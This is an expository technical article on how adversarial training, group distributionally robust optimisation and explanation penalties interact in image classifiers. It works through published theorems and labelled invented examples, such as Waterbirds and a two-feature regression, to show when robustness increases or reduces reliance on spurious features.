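# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness, robustness to distribution shift and interpretability in a single training procedure

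## The three goals and what a conflict between them means

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error on labelled examples. They usually aim for high accuracy on new pictures of the same sort, and often want three further properties. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, to cause errors. Distributional robustness is performance that holds when the test data follow a different distribution from the training data. Interpretability covers explanations and internal representations that people can understand. Researchers have mostly studied these properties two at a time and in image classifiers, so claims about all three together rest largely on inference.

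The Waterbirds dataset makes the goals concrete. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training data, 95% of the water birds appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. The bird is the core feature, because it determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, because it only happens to match the label in the training data. After ordinary training, a standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the group of pictures where it did worst, which is called its worst-group accuracy.

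### Withstanding an attacker

An attacker who wants the network to label a duck as a land bird can slightly adjust the photograph's pixel values. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note in their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, that random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks, whereas almost every picture has some direction in which an imperceptible change alters the label. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a norm. Under the l-infinity norm, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, so an attacker may concentrate much of it on a few pixels. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and attacks under it tend to alter few pixels.

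Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training goal as a minimum around a maximum:

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],\qquad \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

Here x is a picture, y its label, θ the network's parameters and δ the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack. In practice, training approximates it by taking several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, bringing the picture back inside the budget after each one. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered pictures. Adversarial training repeats both parts at every training step because the worst alteration changes as the network changes.

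Robust accuracy always refers to a named attack. A stronger attack may succeed where that one fails, so the figure is an upper limit. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, instead use networks whose output is guaranteed by design never to change by more than the input does, which gives a certified lower limit on robust accuracy.

### Coping with different data

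Photographs can differ from the training data without any attacker. Blur or sensor noise can corrupt the image, or the viewpoint or setting can change, as when a duck is photographed from below or in a bathtub. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites an accuracy loss of 40–45% when object detectors trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, are tested on ObjectNet, which shows objects in households from many angles. A photograph can also break a spurious correlation between label and background, as when a duck appears in a forest.

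Moayeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift and place their own work under one of them. Diversity shift introduces kinds of input that are missing from the training data, while correlation shift changes how a feature relates to the label. They add that methods for distributional robustness often help only against certain shifts. Good results on blurred images of ducks are therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize ducks in forests.

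Sagawa and colleagues trained against the broken correlation directly. They sorted the pictures into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and minimised the loss of the worst group:

$$L_{\text{group}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big],\qquad \min_\theta L_{\text{group}}(\theta)$$

P_g is the distribution of pictures in group g. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs a group label for every training picture and strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. A network that classifies every training picture correctly already has almost no loss in any group, so there is little worst-group loss left to reduce. With a much larger penalty on the size of the parameters, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, almost 25 points higher than ordinary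 training, while average accuracy fell by 0.7 points to 96.6%.

The two losses take a maximum over different things. Adversarial training finds the worst change to each picture and then averages over all pictures, so the 56 water birds on land carry about 1% of the weight. Group DRO averages within each group and then picks the worst group, but it does not account for small changes to individual pictures. One loss can therefore be low while the other is high.

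### Giving readable explanations

The most familiar explanation of an image classifier's output is a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the prediction. People want different properties from such a map. A sparse map gives most of the score to a few parts of the image. A stable map changes little when the input or the output changes slightly. A faithful map matches what the model actually uses, which one can check by removing the marked pixels and seeing how the prediction changes. A map that agrees with human-marked regions highlights the places a person would point to. Another goal is for the network's internal features to be separable, with one direction in its activations for beaks, for example, and another for waves. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, makes this harder.

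A saliency map can be sparse, stable and faithful to the classifier and still mark the wrong region. Suppose the map for a photo of a duck consists of a few dozen bright pixels, all in the water below the bird. The map is stable because slight noise doesn't change it, and faithful because painting over those pixels flips the prediction. The fault is in the classifier, because it uses the water to identify the duck.

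Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, produced a real case of this kind with handwritten digits. They put a 4×4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. Its shade indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Their network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data and 55% on the test data. Two explanation methods, input gradients and LIME, exposed the cause. Input gradients measure how much the output would change with each pixel, while LIME alters parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. For a 7 that the network had labelled 3, both methods identified the square as important.

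Ross and colleagues then turned the explanation into part of the training loss. In general form such a penalty is

$$L_{\text{exp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\Omega(E_\theta(x))\big]$$

where E is the explanation and Ω a number that grows as the explanation gets worse. In their version a person marks the pixels that ought not to matter, and Ω is the sum of the squared input gradients over those pixels. For sparsity, Ω could be the total size of the map's scores. For stability, it could be the distance between the maps of a picture and a slightly altered copy. *ALIGN*, the method in *From Attribution to Action* (2025), trains a second component, a masker, alongside the classifier to confine the model's attention to the object.

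The choice of Ω affects the outcome. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared penalties on wrong regions with rewards for right ones. On clothing images with a similar decoy square, ordinary training gave 58.3% test accuracy. The penalty of Ross and colleagues raised this to 89.4%, while a method that rewards attention to the right region left it at 58.2%. A network can attend to the garment and still use the square. A better map also doesn't guarantee better predictions. On skin-lesion photographs, one penalty cut the score for marking the wrong region from 35.2% to 0.9%, but test accuracy stayed at 88.4%.

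### Adding the goals together

The simplest way to pursue everything in one training run is a weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+a\,L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+b\,L_{\text{group}}(\theta)+c\,L_{\text{exp}}(\theta)$$

L_clean is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures, and the weights a, b and c set how much of one goal the developer will give up for another. The developer may compute the explanation penalty on the clean picture or the attacked one. The developer can also nest the terms, so that training minimises the loss of the worst group under attack, which is a harder goal than lowering the two losses separately. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to the full sum in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. They jointly optimise classification, adversarial robustness and the stability of attributions, and evaluate the result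 on out-of-distribution data.

A single number can rank models that serve several goals only if someone first decides how much weight each goal gets. Researchers therefore compare models by dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, a definition that *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses for language models. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. The four bird classifiers below are invented.

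| Invented model | Robust accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Share of saliency on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 85% | 60% |
| B | 35% | 65% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| D | 55% | 50% | 65% |

If we compare only robust accuracy and worst-group accuracy, B dominates C, and A, B and D form the Pareto frontier. Moving from A to D gains 35 points of robust accuracy and loses 35 points of worst-group accuracy. C joins the frontier when we include the third column, because it has the largest share of its saliency on the bird. Researchers who measure only two of the goals can therefore discard a model that they would keep if they measured all three.

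If a developer ranks the models by a weighted sum of the two accuracies, either A or D scores higher than B whatever the weights, even though neither dominates B. A developer who tries many weights can therefore still miss part of a frontier. The frontier also depends on which models have been trained. A fifth model with 60% robust accuracy, 88% worst-group accuracy and 85% of its saliency on the bird would dominate all four.

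### Four situations that people call a trade-off

The best-studied examples set robust accuracy against clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs. The reasoning applies to any pair of goals.

In some problems, no model can meet both goals, however much data and computing power the developer has. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial two-class task. Each input has one strong feature that matches its class 95% of the time and many weak features, each shifted slightly towards the class. The average of the weak features predicts the class with more than 99% accuracy. An l-infinity attacker who can change each feature by twice the size of that shift can reverse it in every weak feature. An attacked input whose strong feature is right then looks exactly like an unaltered input of the opposite class whose strong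 feature is wrong, so a classifier can get the first right only by getting the second wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the unaltered data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on that data misclassifies at most a fifth of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both measures, and no classifier does much better on both at once.

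The standard objection to applying this result to real photographs is that people recognise birds accurately and are not disturbed by faint pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. Whether the result applies depends on how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if the classes are sufficiently separated relative to the perturbation budget, a classifier exists with perfect accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

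Such a classifier may exist, but the training set may be too small to learn it. Prach and Lampert constructed a problem in which an arbitrary lookup table maps a string of strong binary features to the label. One extra feature, of tiny magnitude, also determines the label by itself. An ordinary learner uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature with a very small perturbation, so a robust learner must learn the table instead, and it can only guess at entries missing from its training data. When the table has at least 64 times as many entries as there are training examples, average robust accuracy stays below 51%, where random guessing would give 50%.

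Another problem with small training sets is that adding correctly labelled examples can raise the error on clean data, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows. Take a linear model with two unknown coefficients whose true values are 1 and 0, and a learner that picks the smallest coefficients consistent with its data. Without data on either, the learner sets both to 0. If one added example shows that they sum to 1, the learner sets both to 0.5, so the second coefficient, which had been correct, is now wrong. If clean inputs vary mostly along that coefficient, the overall error goes up. Examples that determine both coefficients would remove the problem.

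A network of the wrong kind or size can have the same effect as too little data. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every input consists of many values of +1 or −1, each matching the label 51% of the time. A linear classifier that adds them up is almost always right, but an attacker who can move each value by one half can easily flip the sign of the sum. Rounding every value back to +1 or −1 before adding defeats the attack, but a linear classifier cannot round. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

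In a third situation, the data and the network would suffice, but the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, causes the difficulty. Gradient conflict occurs when the gradients of two losses have a negative inner product, so that a small step against one gradient raises the other loss. Suppose that a model has two parameters and the gradients of the two losses are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), with inner product −4. A small step against their sum, (3, 1), lowers the first loss and raises the second, but a small step against (1, 2) lowers both. Chen, Li and colleagues make the same point about weighted sums in language-model training, and several methods, including theirs, search for such shared directions. Gradient conflict therefore does not prove that the goals are incompatible. On the frontier itself, some opposition is unavoidable, because if a small step could still improve both losses, the model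 would not be on the frontier.

Finally, pursuing one goal may change the measure used for another without changing the behaviour of interest. Adversarial training alters a network's input gradients, so a saliency map made from those gradients can look different even if the network uses the same parts of the picture. Friedrich and colleagues tested the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on digits with decoy squares. The penalty cut the score for marking the decoy to 0.0% when measured by input gradients, which the penalty itself shrinks, but only to 13.3% by Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal activations, and 32.1% by LIME. All three scores were lower than after ordinary training, so the improvement was real, but its size depended largely on the explanation method. The same problem can affect accuracy. If adversarial training lowers accuracy by ten points on every kind of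 picture, worst-group accuracy falls by ten points too, although the network depends on backgrounds no more than before.

### Telling the situations apart

A single model that reaches both goals disproves the claim that no such model exists. Establishing that claim requires a proof, because a hundred failed attempts may only mean that there was too little data or that the optimiser was too weak.

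The most direct way to test whether a lack of data is the obstacle is to vary the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between standard and adversarial training shrinks as the training set grows, which they take as a sign that it could vanish with unlimited data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that extra unlabelled data mostly closed the gap in an artificial regression problem. Tsipras and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were plentiful. These findings are consistent if the gap first opens and later narrows as the amount of data increases. The prediction that the gap could vanish is still an extrapolation beyond the amounts of data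 anyone has tried.

The corresponding test for network size is to enlarge the network and keep the data fixed. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) cites work by Javanmard and colleagues in which adversarial training may improve generalisation in models with ample parameters and hurt it in models with too few. To test the optimiser, one changes only the training procedure. If the new procedure finds a model that dominates the old one, the old procedure caused at least part of the earlier trade-off. If a measure is suspect, one can add a second measure that training for the other goal does not directly affect. For the bird classifier, one could swap the backgrounds and count how many predictions change, which does not require a saliency map.

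Many reports of conflict describe a side effect of training on a single objective. Moayeri and colleagues evaluated twenty adversarially trained models and found that they relied on backgrounds more than standard models did. This is good evidence that adversarial training alone does not remove reliance on backgrounds and can worsen it. It is weaker evidence about a joint objective, because adversarial training includes no term that discourages using backgrounds. Measuring a frontier requires training many models for both goals at once, varying the weight on each goal while keeping the data, network size and computing budget the same. Comparing one standard model with one adversarially trained model, like comparing only A and D in the invented table, does not show whether a model better than both was possible.

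## Proofs that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

When an adversarially trained network relies on backgrounds, the training objective itself may be the cause. Researchers can study this mathematically by assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation, then working out which model best meets the training objective. The proofs use simple models, most of them linear, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Most of the features follow normal distributions. The first proofs concerned clean and robust accuracy, and later ones applied similar reasoning to core and spurious features.

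### The cost in clean accuracy

In the two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1, with probability p. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Averaging the weak features gives 99% clean accuracy once η is at least 3/√d. With 10,000 weak features, an η of 0.03 is enough, and an l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the sign of each feature's mean. The same budget barely affects the strong feature, because its values are +1 and −1.

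The 19% limit on robust accuracy given earlier is one case of a theorem about the clean error e, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

For p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, and the limit falls to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%. Within this limit, both accuracies depend on the training goal. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine (a standard linear method) trained in the ordinary way has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, whereas adversarial training gives it an accuracy of p on both.

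The strong feature in the example need not be a core feature. In Waterbirds the background matches the label 95% of the time, which is the value of p in the example. Suppose the strong feature is the background and the weak features are fine details of plumage. The adversarially trained classifier then uses only the background, so it is right on 95% of pictures, attacked or not, and wrong on every water bird over land. Tsipras and colleagues did not make this argument, and real pictures do not divide so neatly into one strong feature and thousands of weak ones, but their construction allows a classifier to have high robust accuracy and low worst-group accuracy.

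Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, described the conflict in a more general way, by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its nearby decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. In their example, the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in successive intervals of length ε. A classifier that reproduces these labels has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores the input and always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so its natural and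 robust errors are both 50%, and its robust accuracy is therefore higher.

Their training method, TRADES, puts a weight on the second part:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here f is a score whose sign gives the predicted label, and φ is a loss that gets smaller as its argument grows. The first term is lower when the predicted label is correct, and the second is lower when the altered input x′ gets the same label as the original, whether or not that label is correct. In the interval example, a very large λ leads to the classifier that reproduces the labels, and a λ near zero leads to the constant one. Neither term depends on how the classifier arrives at its label. A classifier that recognises ducks by the water around them can do well on both terms if the test pictures also show ducks on water and small changes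 to the pictures do not hide the water.

The amount of clean accuracy lost to robustness depends on the data. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, computed this loss for two classes with normally distributed features and an l-infinity attacker. If the features are uncorrelated and the classes equally common, the best robust classifier is also the most accurate one only if the class averages are equally far apart on every informative feature, which they consider unimaginable in practice. But when ε, the most the attacker can change any feature, is small compared with the separation between the classes, the loss is at most proportional to ε². Tsipras and colleagues found a much larger loss because their attacker can completely reverse every weak feature.

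### The reply from well-separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* disputes that conclusions from such examples apply to photographs. It calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such data, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its label stays the same.

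The paper then measures the separation in the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. All distances use the l-infinity norm.

| Dataset | Distance between the closest training images of different classes | Usual budget ε | Distance as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
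| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, as the theorem requires, if we exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The smallest distances between test images and training images of another class are somewhat larger. The construction of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value and the two classes overlap. Its bound also requires a budget at least twice the shift of each weak feature, whereas the usual budgets are small compared with the measured separation.

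This is a good reason to doubt that the conflict is built into these benchmarks, but it is not a method for avoiding it. The measurements cover finite samples, and the nearest-class rule requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%. Robust accuracy against a ten-step gradient attack was about 93% on the training images but 43.5% on new ones, which suggests a failure to generalise. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to TRADES on the house numbers raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Some of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from robustness therefore came from the training method.

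The theorem does not address reliance on backgrounds. It concerns differences between whole images, so a difference between water and forest separates two classes just as well as a difference between two birds. A classifier can satisfy the theorem perfectly on the training distribution and still fail when the backgrounds change.

### How an attack makes a spurious feature useful

Moayeri and colleagues study this problem using linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The outcome is Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where X is a list of normally distributed features with mean zero, θ* is the list of true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, and W is independent noise. The spurious features correlate with the core features, but their true weights are all zero, so they add no information about Y once the core features are known.

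With unlimited data, ordinary training therefore recovers θ* and ignores the spurious features. To see what adversarial training does, take a model with weights θ and write r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ for its error on one example. An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ε‖θ‖_q for an attacker with budget ε in the l_p norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some attack achieves it. The attacker picks the direction that makes the existing error larger, so the worst squared error on that example is

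$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|r|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Expanding the square and averaging over examples gives E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q E|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q². The error r is normally distributed with mean zero. If s² is its variance, which is the ordinary squared error, then E[r²] = s² and E|r| = c₁s with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Writing c₂ = 1 − c₁² and completing the square yields their Theorem 1:

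$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,s^2+\big(c_1 s+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

Adversarial training in this setting is ordinary training with an added penalty on large weights. The form of the penalty depends on the attack's norm. It uses the largest absolute weight for an l1 attack, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an l2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an l-infinity attack.

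Adversarial training penalizes large weights, which pushes the model to put less weight on the core features. This leaves part of the outcome unexplained, and a spurious feature that correlates with the core ones can predict some of the remainder. Under an l2 attack, the penalty depends on the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A small weight on the spurious feature barely increases that length, so using the feature lowers the training loss. Under an l1 attack, the spurious feature's weight adds no penalty until it exceeds the largest other weight. Under an l-infinity attack, the same amount of weight adds the same penalty on any feature, and putting it on the core feature usually improves prediction more.

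Moayeri and colleagues describe the same thing as a game. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can direct the whole budget at them. If the model also uses spurious features, an l1 or l2 attacker must either divide the budget or leave some of the features the model uses unchanged. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full ε, so it doesn't have to make this choice.

### A two-feature example

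The figures in this invented example come from applying the theorem. Let Y = x₁ + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The core feature x₁ and the spurious feature x₂ each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One model uses only the core feature, with weights (1, 0), and the other gives both features equal weight, with (0.5, 0.5). The attack budget is 0.5 throughout.

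The shared model's ordinary error is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ plus the noise. This error has a variance of 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 1.8) + 0.01 = 0.06. The model's weights have a Euclidean length of 0.707, so its loss under the l2 attack is 0.363 × 0.06 + (0.798 × 0.245 + 0.5 × 0.707)² = 0.323. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Mean squared error | Core model (1, 0) | Shared model (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
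| No attack | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| l1 attack | 0.340 | 0.220 |
| l2 attack | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| l-infinity attack | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| l-infinity attack, x₂ scaled up threefold | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| No attack, correlation falls to zero | 0.010 | 0.510 |
| l2 attack, correlation falls to zero | 0.340 | 1.038 |

An l2 attacker can move the core model's prediction by 0.5 by changing x₁ by 0.5. The best l2 attack on the shared model changes each feature by 0.354 and moves the prediction by only 0.354. This reduction outweighs the shared model's extra ordinary error of 0.05. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by 0.5, which moves the shared model's prediction by 0.5, so sharing adds ordinary error without reducing the effect of this attack.

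Multiplying x₂ by three and cutting its weight to a third leaves every clean prediction unchanged. But the l-infinity attacker can still change x₂ by only 0.5, and that change now has a third of its former effect, so sharing is again the better choice. The scale of a feature therefore matters under an l-infinity attack, even when the feature carries the same information.

Using a smaller weight reduces the core-only model's adversarial loss a little. Under the l2 attack, the best core-only weight is about 0.93, with a loss of 0.322, just below that of the equal split. But the weights (0.7, 0.25), which also use x₂, give a lower loss of 0.264. Under the unscaled l-infinity attack, by contrast, the best model gives x₂ no weight.

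In this example, the shared model is more robust than the core model only while the spurious correlation holds. If the correlation falls to zero at test time, the shared model's ordinary error rises to 0.51, while the core model's stays at 0.01. The shared model also does worse under attack, with a loss of 1.038 compared with 0.340 for the core model.

Moayeri and colleagues ran a larger version with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the share of the squared weights that falls on spurious features. This share rose with the attack budget under l1 and l2 attacks. Under l1 attacks it levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious, three fifths here, because penalizing the largest weight pushes all weights towards the same size. Under l-infinity attacks the model did not rely on the spurious features until the researchers scaled them up, and then reliance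 grew with both the scale and the budget. They then compared adversarially trained models that could use every feature with models restricted to the core ones, and added random noise to the relationship between core and spurious features. The models that used every feature were consistently more vulnerable to this shift, regardless of which model had performed better before it.

The formula in the theorem is exact, but the claim that reliance grows comes from minimising it in particular cases. Moayeri and colleagues state two limits. Their core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, like a bird and its background, but a colour or texture can belong to both. The theorem also concerns the expected loss, not the loss on a finite training set. They found a similar difference between l2 and l-infinity training in image classifiers. Their theory does not explain why some l-infinity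 models relied on backgrounds less than ordinary models did.

### When an attack reduces the reliance

In the regression problem of Moayeri and colleagues, ordinary training gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training cannot reduce reliance on them. Real classifiers, such as those trained on Waterbirds, use spurious features even after ordinary training. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse a classification problem in which the ordinary classifier also uses the spurious feature, so an attack can either increase or decrease its reliance on that feature.

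Their input has a core part and a spurious part. The core part varies around one average for each label. The spurious part does the same for a second attribute, such as the background, which agrees with the label with probability ζ. For Waterbirds ζ would be 0.95. Each part has a separability, m₁ for core and m₂ for spurious, which measures how far apart its two clusters are relative to their spread. It is defined as

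$$m_i=\mu_i^{T}\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i$$

where μᵢ and −μᵢ are the two cluster centres and Σᵢ the covariance within each cluster. A picture can show a bird only faintly, so even a spurious background helps to predict the label.

Without an attack, the best linear classifier weights the spurious part by a factor τ relative to the core part. A τ of 0 means that the classifier ignores the spurious part, and a τ of 1 means that it uses the spurious part as though the attribute always agreed with the label. The factor satisfies

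$$\tau=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{\tau\,m_1m_2}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\Big)$$

τ rises as the correlation gets stronger and falls as the core part becomes more separable. With m₁ = m₂ = 1 and ζ = 0.95, the equation gives a τ of about 0.76. The classifier is then right on about 92% of inputs whose background matches the label and on 58% of the rest. A classifier that ignored the background would be right on 84% of each group.

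Adversarial training is difficult to analyse because the attack changes whenever the model does, so Wang and colleagues study a two-stage procedure instead. They fit a classifier to unaltered data, use it once to compute an attack on every training input, and fit a second classifier to the altered inputs. They then compare the two classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious attribute is independent of the label. They measure robustness to this shift by averaging the group accuracies, which is less demanding than using worst-group accuracy. To compare norms fairly, they set the l2 budget to the l-infinity budget times the square root of the number of input dimensions.

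Under l-infinity attacks the result depends on both the correlation and the separabilities:

- With a moderate correlation, the attack improves accuracy under the shift over a wide range of separabilities.
- With a very strong correlation, it still improves accuracy if the core part is the more separable one.
- With a very strong correlation and a more separable spurious part, it reduces accuracy.

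A rough calculation makes the pattern plausible. Suppose the core and spurious parts are each a single number with cluster centres at +1 and −1, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label 70% of the time. The average signal towards the correct label is then 1 from the core part and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from the spurious part. An l-infinity attack of 0.1 reduces both signals by 0.1, which is 10% of the core signal and 25% of the spurious one, so the background becomes relatively less useful to the second classifier. If the attribute instead agrees 95% of the time and the spurious centres are at +2 and −2, the average spurious signal is 1.8. The attack then removes less than 6% of the spurious signal but still 10% of the core signal, so the background becomes relatively more useful.

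An l2 attack instead changes each number in proportion to the weight that the first classifier gave it, so it takes most from whatever that classifier used most. In their l2 simulations, Wang and colleagues saw only scattered improvements, which they attribute to noise. This agrees with the results of Moayeri and colleagues.

The two papers also agree on the unfavourable l-infinity case, in which the spurious feature is hard for the attacker to disguise, but one describes this feature by its scale and the other by its separability. Multiplying a feature by three changes its scale but not its separability, because the distance between the clusters and the spread within them grow together. Wang and colleagues fixed the spread in their main calculations, so more separable features also had larger values. Their tests therefore cannot show which property matters more.

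Wang and colleagues ran their simulations on two-dimensional artificial data with linear classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training, with a fresh attack at every step, gave the same pattern as the two-stage version, although they have no proof that it must. Their theoretical calculations used an attack budget of 0.01, against cluster centres between 0.5 and 3, so the results mainly concern the direction of a small change. They did not test photographs, because they know of no easy way to measure or control separability in them. Neither paper proves anything about deep networks, which learn their own features during training. The two papers show that the sign of the effect depends on the attacker's norm and on the data, so no general theorem can say that adversarial training always increases reliance on spurious features.

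### Which shifts adversarial training covers

Adversarial training is itself a form of distributional robustness, but for one kind of shift. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution in some set around the training distribution. The choice of set determines which shifts the training covers. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its data points:

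$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

P₀ is the training distribution, W the Wasserstein distance and ρ the total budget. The transport cost of a point is typically the squared distance it moves. Sinha and colleagues make the cost of changing a label infinite so that the attacker can't change labels.

A search over all distributions within the budget sounds impossible, but a duality theorem reduces it to a search around each example. For each training input x₀, the method looks for a nearby x that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

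$$L(\theta,x,y)-\gamma\,c(x,x_0)$$

Here c measures the size of the move and γ sets how heavily the search penalizes it. The method then adjusts the model to reduce the loss at the x it found, as adversarial training does. If the loss varies smoothly with the input and γ is high enough, the search has a single peak that simple gradient steps can find, and Sinha and colleagues can guarantee an upper limit on the loss for every distribution within the budget. A γ this high allows only small to moderate shifts. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

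The adversarial training of the earlier sections has a fixed limit for each picture. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, point out that it belongs to the same family. It corresponds to a Wasserstein distance that counts the largest movement of any point instead of the average. They also derive the worst-case loss of linear regression when the limit applies to the root-mean-square movement in the l2 norm:

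$$\big(s+\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2$$

This is the formula of Moayeri and colleagues with c₁ replaced by 1 and c₂ by 0. The loss is somewhat higher because the attacker can perturb some examples less in order to perturb more those where the model's error is already largest. The incentive to use spurious features remains. In the two-feature example with a budget of 0.5, the loss is 0.360 for the core model, 0.358 for the equal split and 0.289 for the weights (0.7, 0.25).

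Adversarial robustness also provides robustness to a natural shift when the shift changes each input only slightly. If a new camera adds slight noise to every photograph and the noise stays within the perturbation budget, a low adversarial loss guarantees a low loss on the new photographs.

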